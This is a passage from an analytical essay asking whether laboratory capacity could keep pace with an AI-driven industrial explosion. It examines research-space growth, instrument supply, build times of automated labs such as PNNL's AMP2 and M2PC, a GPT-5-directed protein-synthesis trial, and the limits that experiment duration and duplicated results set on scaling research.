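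University laboratories have grown slowly. NCSES's *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions* shows that research space grew by 13% between 2013 and 2023, a rate that would double it in 55 years. Engineering space grew by 26% and space for biology and biomedicine by only 7%. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, research space grew by an average of 4.9% every two years from 1988 to 2015, a rate that would double it in 29 years.

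Growth was faster when more money was available. As the budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled over several years, university research space rose from 155.1 million square feet in 2001 to 172.6 million in 2003, according to Inside Higher Ed. At that rate, the space would have doubled in 13 years. The expansion was large by historical standards, but universities also spent the extra money on people and projects, so it does not show how fast they could have built if buildings had been their priority.

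### Diverting part of GDP

American GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023, so 0.1% of it is $28 billion a year and 1% is $280 billion. The next table shows how long extra spending at each rate would take to double the research capital stock if current spending continued to maintain the existing stock. It leaves out construction time and assumes prices stay the same.

| Value of the present stock | Extra 0.1% of GDP, no wear on the new capital | Extra 1% of GDP, no wear | Extra 1% of GDP, 10% yearly wear |
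|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 11 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| $500 billion | 18 years | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| $1 trillion | 36 years | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |

If 10% of capital wears out each year and GDP stays constant, spending an extra 0.1% of GDP would never double the stock in any of these cases, because once it had added $280 billion of capital, the whole sum would go on replacements. An extra 1% would double a $500 billion stock in two years. Even without robots, research capital would at first grow by 56% a year, about as fast as Binder's automated economy.

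Growth would then slow. The second doubling would take almost six years, and the stock would level off at 6.6 times its present size, short of a third doubling. A small sector can therefore outgrow the economy for several years by taking investment from other uses, but to keep growing after that it needs a larger share of output or a larger economy.

Government research funding followed a similar course during the Cold War. According to NCSES, American federal funding for research and development doubled in real terms between 1953 and 1957, growing by about 20% a year. It then took until 1983 to double again. The growth rate in the first four years was close to 17% a year, the faster of the two rates that Davidson assumed for chip research. But these figures measure spending, which includes salaries, and the stock of laboratories probably grew more slowly.

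Technology companies already divert capital on this scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital spending of the five largest American ones at $380 billion in 2025, a little over 1% of GDP, and cite forecasts that it will roughly double in 2026. The part that buys chips for AI experiments expands research capital. This spending shows that companies can raise 1% of GDP for one kind of asset. Wachter and Wachter add that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and investors in chemistry or biology laboratories would want a similar prospect of profit.

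Higher prices could reduce how much the extra money buys. If AI could suddenly do all human work, Binder expects investors in automated factories to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. If laboratories cost twice as much to build and equip, spending an extra 1% of GDP on them would double a stock now worth $500 billion in 4.4 years instead of two.

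### Could instrument makers keep up?

About 60% of the capital that companies buy for research is equipment. If the extra money were divided the same way, 0.1% of GDP would add $17 billion a year to the $23 billion that companies now spend on research equipment. An extra 1% would add about $170 billion, making their demand eight times as high as now. Manufacturers would see a smaller increase because they also sell to universities, hospitals, factories and other countries, but many would still have to multiply their output.

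Production of new equipment is small compared with the existing stock. Business research capital receives new investment worth about 14% of its value each year, of which 10% replaces what has worn out. If equipment has the same ratios and laboratories can afford everything that manufacturers make for them, the stock would grow as follows:

| Output of research equipment | Time until the stock of equipment doubles |
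|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.0 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 4.7 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 8.2 years |
| Stays constant | Never (levels off at 40% above today's stock) |

Even if instrument makers doubled their output every year, laboratories would still need three years to double their equipment. A budget of 1% of GDP would pay for a doubling in two years, so supply would still be the tighter limit.

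Supply could grow quickly at first. Factories that now work 40 hours a week could double their output twice by running continuously, even before any new ones opened, if they had enough workers or robots and their suppliers kept up. Laboratories could also outbid other buyers. If half of all suitable instruments now go to hospitals and factories, laboratories could double their purchases without any increase in production. But at that rate their stock of instruments would take about eight years to double, and hospitals would go without new equipment.

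New instrument factories would not cost much either. Even if a factory needed $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, making another $23 billion of instruments a year would take about $70 billion, or about 0.25% of American GDP. Instrument makers could therefore start extra factories early, as Binder expects chipmakers to do.

This works only if manufacturers know in advance what laboratories will want and can get the parts. An electron microscope needs electron sources, lenses, vacuum pumps and detectors, and a shortage of any one delays the whole instrument. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a critic of Binder's view on chips suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck only after the economy's fourth doubling. Instrument makers would have less time to prepare, because the eightfold rise in demand, equal to three doublings, would come at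 the very start.

Binder's transition model cannot show whether makers of measuring instruments could increase output fast enough, because the American industry classification puts them in the same broad sector as makers of computers and chips. The model has only 71 sectors, so its planner can in effect switch a computer factory to making mass spectrometers. The first doubling of laboratory equipment takes three years if manufacturers can double output every year, and eight if they can double it only every five years. The available figures do not narrow that range.

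Laboratories would probably get simple equipment first. Many suppliers can make incubators, pumps and benches. Robots that move samples share parts with other robots. A field that depends mainly on such equipment could expand years before one that needs rare instruments, even if both receive the same funding.

### Laboratories and factories at the same time

Forethought warns that some research may have to wait for the industrial explosion. For the first few doublings of laboratories, this applies only to fields whose equipment the existing economy cannot supply. Research in other fields could start as soon as funders decided to pay for it.

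Building laboratories early would delay industrial growth only slightly. In Binder's simple model, with g = 0.6, lowering investment in the automated sector from 13% to 12% of GDP delays the doubling of output by about six and a half weeks. Redirecting that 1% of GDP to laboratories would be enough to double research capital in about two years, not counting construction time. The delay to output would be longer if laboratories and robot factories needed the same scarce machine tools.

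Later growth in laboratories would depend on growth in the wider economy. Suppose that laboratories receive an extra 1% of output from the first day, take two years to build, and start from a stock worth $500 billion, and that total output grows in step with energy in Binder's version with 50% savings and a six-month lag. Research capital would reach 2.4 times today's level when output has doubled, after 4.3 years, and 4.2 times when output has quadrupled, after 6.6 years. Laboratories would then roughly keep pace with industry through the transition, if instrument makers could supply the equipment.

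## Do real laboratories behave like the factories in the models?

The estimate that laboratories could keep pace with industry assumes that a laboratory takes two years to build. Binder expects robot crews to finish buildings in general faster, in three to six months. One recent automated laboratory opened about that quickly, but it moved into an existing building. Laboratories that need a new building take years, and faster construction would not shorten the experiments done in them.

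### Build times and costs

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Richland, Washington, recently equipped one automated laboratory and has begun building a larger one. The smaller one, AMP2, is for studying microbes that live without oxygen. The robot maker Ginkgo Bioworks announced on July 30, 2025, that it had won a $4.66 million contract to install AMP2's 18 devices in a sealed chamber (Ginkgo Bioworks, *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory*, 2025). The US energy secretary commissioned AMP2 on December 4 (Rickey, *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*), and it began operating in January 2026 (PNNL, *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI*, 2026).

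AMP2 therefore took about half a year from announcement to operation, not counting the competition in which PNNL chose the supplier. It didn't need a new building, because the equipment went into an 1,800-square-foot laboratory at PNNL's Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL). According to EMSL's *Unleashing the Power of Microbes* (2025), AMP2 would serve a government research programme first and open to the wider research community only in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

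The larger laboratory, M2PC, will have more than 100 connected instruments in a new 30,800-square-foot extension. The dates below come from Baker and Mans's *EMSL Science Drivers and Scope Workshop for Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability* (2021), PNNL's tender (2025), and EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Workshop on the laboratory's scope | December 2021 |
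| Government approval | Fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) |
| Tender for the robots | Open by January 2025 |
| Contracts | November 2025 |
| Groundbreaking | October 20, 2026 |
| First outside users | Planned for 2029 |

M2PC will take about five years from approval to opening if it stays on schedule. Tendering and design take up roughly half of that, which leaves two to three years for construction, installation and validation (checking that the instruments give reliable results). The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Biological and Environmental Research*, lists $19 million for the project in each of the two previous years and asks for another $35 million. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) puts its contract for the robots at up to $47 million over four years.

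Carnegie Mellon University tried to build an automated laboratory faster by using a building it already owned in Pittsburgh. Castellanos (2021) reported that the $40 million project, with about 200 types of machine, would start that autumn and finish by the summer of 2022. By January 2023, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023), the university expected to finish construction that May and begin full operation that autumn, about two years after the project was due to start.

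Ordinary laboratories also take longer to set up if they need a new building. Fitting out benches in an existing one should take no longer than installing AMP2, because the equipment is simpler. In January 2019, PNNL awarded a $64.2 million contract to design and construct a building for energy research, and construction was expected to start at the end of that year or in early 2020 (Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business, 2019). If construction then takes one to two years, as Binder says it does for most factories, the total from contract to completion is two to three years.

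A pilot plant, which tests an industrial process on a small scale, is the research facility most like a factory. It probably takes about as long to build as a factory, plus time for permits and for getting an untried process to run. The largest scientific facilities take far longer. CERN, the European particle physics organisation, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008, even though the tunnel already existed.

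Most of the money in an automated laboratory goes to equipment. PNNL's energy research building cost about $440 to $580 per square foot under the 2019 contract. Carnegie Mellon's laboratory costs $2,500 per square foot, and AMP2's equipment alone cost about $2,600 per square foot. Equipment delays therefore matter more for such laboratories than construction delays. Binder's main calculation assumes that equipment sits unused for an average of one month. If all equipment in the economy took as long as AMP2's, with spending spread evenly over the project, it would sit unused for an average of nearly three months. According to his table, this would lower the growth rate only slightly, from about 0.66 to 0.63 a year.

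### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the process as a cycle. The software starts with a model of how experimental conditions affect the outcome. It selects one or more experiments, translates them into instructions for the machines, analyses the measurements and updates the model.

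*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives an explicit formula for choosing experiments. Software scores each possible experiment by adding the expected usefulness of the result to the information it would provide, then subtracting the experiment's cost and risk, and picks the one with the highest score. An expensive experiment can score highest if it would settle an important question, but an experiment whose result is nearly certain in advance rarely does.

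In Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, each cart holds a robotic arm and a single instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator. A track carries plastic plates of samples between carts, and scheduling software runs many experiments on the same carts at once. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Autonomous lab accelerates discoveries to harness power of microbes* describes Proteus, an automated laboratory for microbes with a carousel that stores samples from several experiments. The instruments can therefore work on one experiment while the microbes in another are growing, which reduces idle time.

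In an automated laboratory, people usually fix the goal, the workflow and the instruments before a series of experiments begins, and the software looks for the best settings within those limits (*Physical AI*, 2026). A scientist who changes the question may need different equipment and have to wait again for it to be delivered and installed.

### Measured performance

In one of the largest published trials, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 directed experiments in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory for six months. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. Each plate it designed had 384 small wells, which held 78 different mixtures in four copies each and samples for comparison.

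The robots processed 480 plates in six rounds and tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 160 a day. The paper also gives totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the same six months, about a fifth more, so comparisons with other laboratories depend on which count is used. The pace rose from about 60 plates a month in the first three rounds to about 120 in the last three.

The ingredients for testing one mixture in four copies cost about ten cents, based on the cost of the best recipe. This excludes plates, machines and staff. Smith and colleagues argue that materials account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories and that staff account for little.

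They describe the human work in the laboratory as mainly preparing, loading and unloading materials. But Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the robots, tested by hand how well the machines dispensed different liquids, and improved the cell extract and the DNA between rounds. They bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, too.

The main result also depended on manual work. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, but both figures are for reactions that people tested by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The automated tests found good candidates, which people then had to confirm under different conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states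 that the work needed experienced operators and that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) compares a series of chemical experiments directed by people with one directed by an AI agent. Judging from the figures, people directed about 50 experiments and the agent directed 23.

| | Directed by people | Directed by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Materials per experiment | €4.59 | €4.26 |
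| Total cost per experiment | €4.65 | €8.81 |
| Total cost of the series | €232.51 | €202.58 |

The AI agent's model calls cost more than the chemistry, so each experiment became almost twice as expensive. The whole series still cost 13% less because the agent ran fewer experiments. These figures exclude the operator's time, which the researchers did not measure. That time matters because a need for human help could limit how many automated laboratories can run.

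Other throughput figures are harder to interpret. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. At that rate it could test 360 a day, but only if its robots could also make 360 catalysts a day and no test failed. Throughput figures would be easier to interpret if reports also stated how long a batch takes, how many devices work in parallel and what failed attempts cost, as *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends.

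### Announced capacity

Figures for planned laboratories are mostly about equipment. *Ginkgo Bioworks Spins Off Biosecurity Unit, Doubles Autonomous Lab Racks to 100* reports a plan to expand Ginkgo's Boston laboratory from about 50 racks to 100. In August 2026, Ginkgo also announced four automated laboratories at universities, including Caltech and MIT. Doubling the number of racks would double the number of experiments only if customers kept each rack as busy as before and staff prepared twice as much material.

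Laboratories also announce how much time they expect to save. EMSL expects M2PC to shorten some experiments from years to months or even weeks, but it will not open until 2029. AMP2 is already running. PNNL says that in its first two months AMP2 identified biological pathways for recovering minerals, but does not give the number of experiments.

The plans also keep people in the laboratory. Rickey writes that engineers will run and maintain PNNL's automated systems at all times. PNNL researchers have built an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports that the system still needs expert supervision.

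### Experiments with a minimum duration

A second production line can halve the time a factory takes to fill an order, but a second laboratory often cannot shorten an experiment, because the experiment's length depends on the process being studied. Cells need time to grow, materials need time to age, and doctors have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment has late side effects.

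BacterAI, an automated system that worked out which nutrients two species of bacteria need, faced this limit. According to ScienceBlog, it tested hundreds of combinations of amino acids a day and chose new ones each morning based on the previous day's results. It was making accurate predictions within nine days. Twice as many robots could have tested twice as many combinations, but the results would still not have been ready until the next morning.

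GPT-5's experiments were much further from the limit set by the chemistry. The protein mixtures usually needed 20 hours in an incubator, which would allow a new round almost every day. The six rounds took six months because the robots had to work through 32 to 146 plates per round, and people had to fix problems and order ingredients. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More instruments and quicker help could have made the rounds many times faster. For experiments like these, the modellers are right to expect large gains from more equipment.

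The longer a project's experiments take, the less AI can shorten the project by thinking faster. Suppose a team developing a protective coating puts each version through a three-month ageing test and designs the next version after seeing how the last one failed. If the analysis and design between tests also take three months, ten rounds take five years. AI that did the analysis and design instantly would cut this to 30 months. If the number of laboratories doubled every year, there would be 5.7 times as many by then, and they could develop 5.7 times as many coatings side by side, but each coating would still take 30 months.

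A team with many laboratories could save time by testing several possible next versions in advance. For example, if each test has only two possible results and the team already knows what it would try after each, it can test the first version and both possible successors at once. It can then ignore the successor that the first version's result rules out.

| Rounds tested at once | Tests running in parallel | Total time |
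|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 2 | 3 | 15 months |
| 5 | 31 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3 months |

Abundant laboratories can therefore replace some of the waiting, but the number of tests needed rises steeply. If each test had ten possible results instead of two, running all ten rounds at once would take more than a billion tests. The method also fails when the next experiment needs something the previous one produces, such as a strain of bacteria that has evolved for three months.

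The standard idea production function leaves out the limit that experiment time puts on progress. In this function, extra research effort speeds up progress equally whether experiments take a minute or a year.

### Custom-built laboratories

Forethought's forecast of accelerating growth relies on learning curves, but laboratories differ from one another far more than robots or solar panels do. PNNL's microscopes, for example, needed their own $4.96 million wing with eight rooms almost free of vibration, noise and electromagnetic interference, according to Interference Technology's *New DOE Lab to Feature EMI Shielding*. Builders of such a wing learn little that would help them build an oxygen-free chamber for microbes.

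Building many different designs slows learning because each design is built fewer times. Suppose the cost of a laboratory halves after every three doublings in the number built. If a company builds 64 copies of one design, it goes through six doublings, and the cost of each new one falls to a quarter. If it builds eight copies each of eight designs, each design goes through only three doublings, and the cost falls to half. If all 64 laboratories are different, the cost may hardly fall.

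PNNL's two orders from Ginkgo show no obvious saving so far. AMP2 cost about $260,000 per device, and the contract for M2PC, the larger laboratory, allows up to about $470,000 per instrument. The comparison is rough because M2PC will have different instruments and its contract also covers joint design work.

Standard parts could make laboratories more like factory products. Ginkgo's carts have the same arm and track connection whatever instrument they hold, so the company can learn from every cart even if no two laboratories have the same layout. This standardization helps less with the instruments themselves, and not at all with a wind tunnel or a particle accelerator.

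### Duplicated results

A second steel mill produces as much steel as the first, but a second laboratory that repeats the first one's experiment produces much less new information. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising experiments and laboratories choose among them at random. After 1,000 runs, they would have tried only about 632 different experiments. After 10,000 runs, they would have tried nearly all 1,000, so ten times the capacity would yield only about 58% more results.

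The exponent λ in the idea production function accounts for duplicated research in a general way. At λ = 0.75, ten times the research effort makes progress 5.6 times as fast. That estimate is reasonable if new laboratories spread over many questions, but far too high if they all work on the same few.

GPT-5's work on protein synthesis duplicated some earlier work. It suggested several cheaper ingredients before anyone gave it the study that held the previous record, which had already used them. Laboratories could avoid much of this duplication by sharing their plans and results. *Physical AI* describes a platform, InternLab, that would let institutions use one another's instruments through a common network. Persuading competing drug companies to reveal which experiments had failed would be harder.

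Some duplication is necessary, because a single result may be wrong. In 2023, one automated laboratory reported 43 new materials. The report was later corrected, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* recommends that scientists treat the materials as compounds the laboratory made, rather than as 43 confirmed discoveries. It also calls for more novelty checks and independent replication. These use experimental capacity without adding discoveries, so the number of discoveries can grow more slowly than the number of experiments.

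### Where a six-month build time matters

By the earlier formula, if laboratories open L years later than a model assumes, their number falls by a factor of e^(gL). The next table compares real build times with six months, the upper end of Binder's range. Build times run from approval or contract to operation, because funders usually fix a laboratory's size at the start, when the economy is smaller.

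| Facility | Time to operation | Capacity left if the economy grows 3% a year | Capacity left at a growth rate of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated equipment in an existing laboratory (AMP2) | 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| Automated laboratory in a converted building (Carnegie Mellon, plan of 2023) | 2 years | 96% | 41% |
| Ordinary laboratory building or pilot plant (assumed time) | 2.5 years | 94% | 31% |
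| Automated laboratory in a new building (M2PC, planned) | 5 years | 88% | 7% |
| Large Hadron Collider | 13.75 years | 68% | 0.04% |

At today's growth rate, the six-month assumption makes a large difference only for facilities like the collider, but at a growth rate of 0.59 a year it matters for every laboratory that needs a new or converted building. At that rate, a collider with the same build time would open when the economy was more than 3,000 times as large as when the project was approved. The choice between three and six months matters much less, since the extra three months reduce capacity by only 14%.

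Robots and AI could shorten these times. If tenders and design took no time, M2PC would take about two and a half years, and the capacity left would rise from 7% to about 31%. To match the modellers' assumption, builders would also have to construct, equip and validate the laboratory five times as fast as PNNL plans to.

Laboratories that fit into existing buildings avoid most of the delay. At AMP2's price, 0.1% of American GDP would pay for about 6,000 such platforms a year. They would take up less than 5% of American universities' existing research space, but manufacturers would have to supply about 108,000 devices a year.
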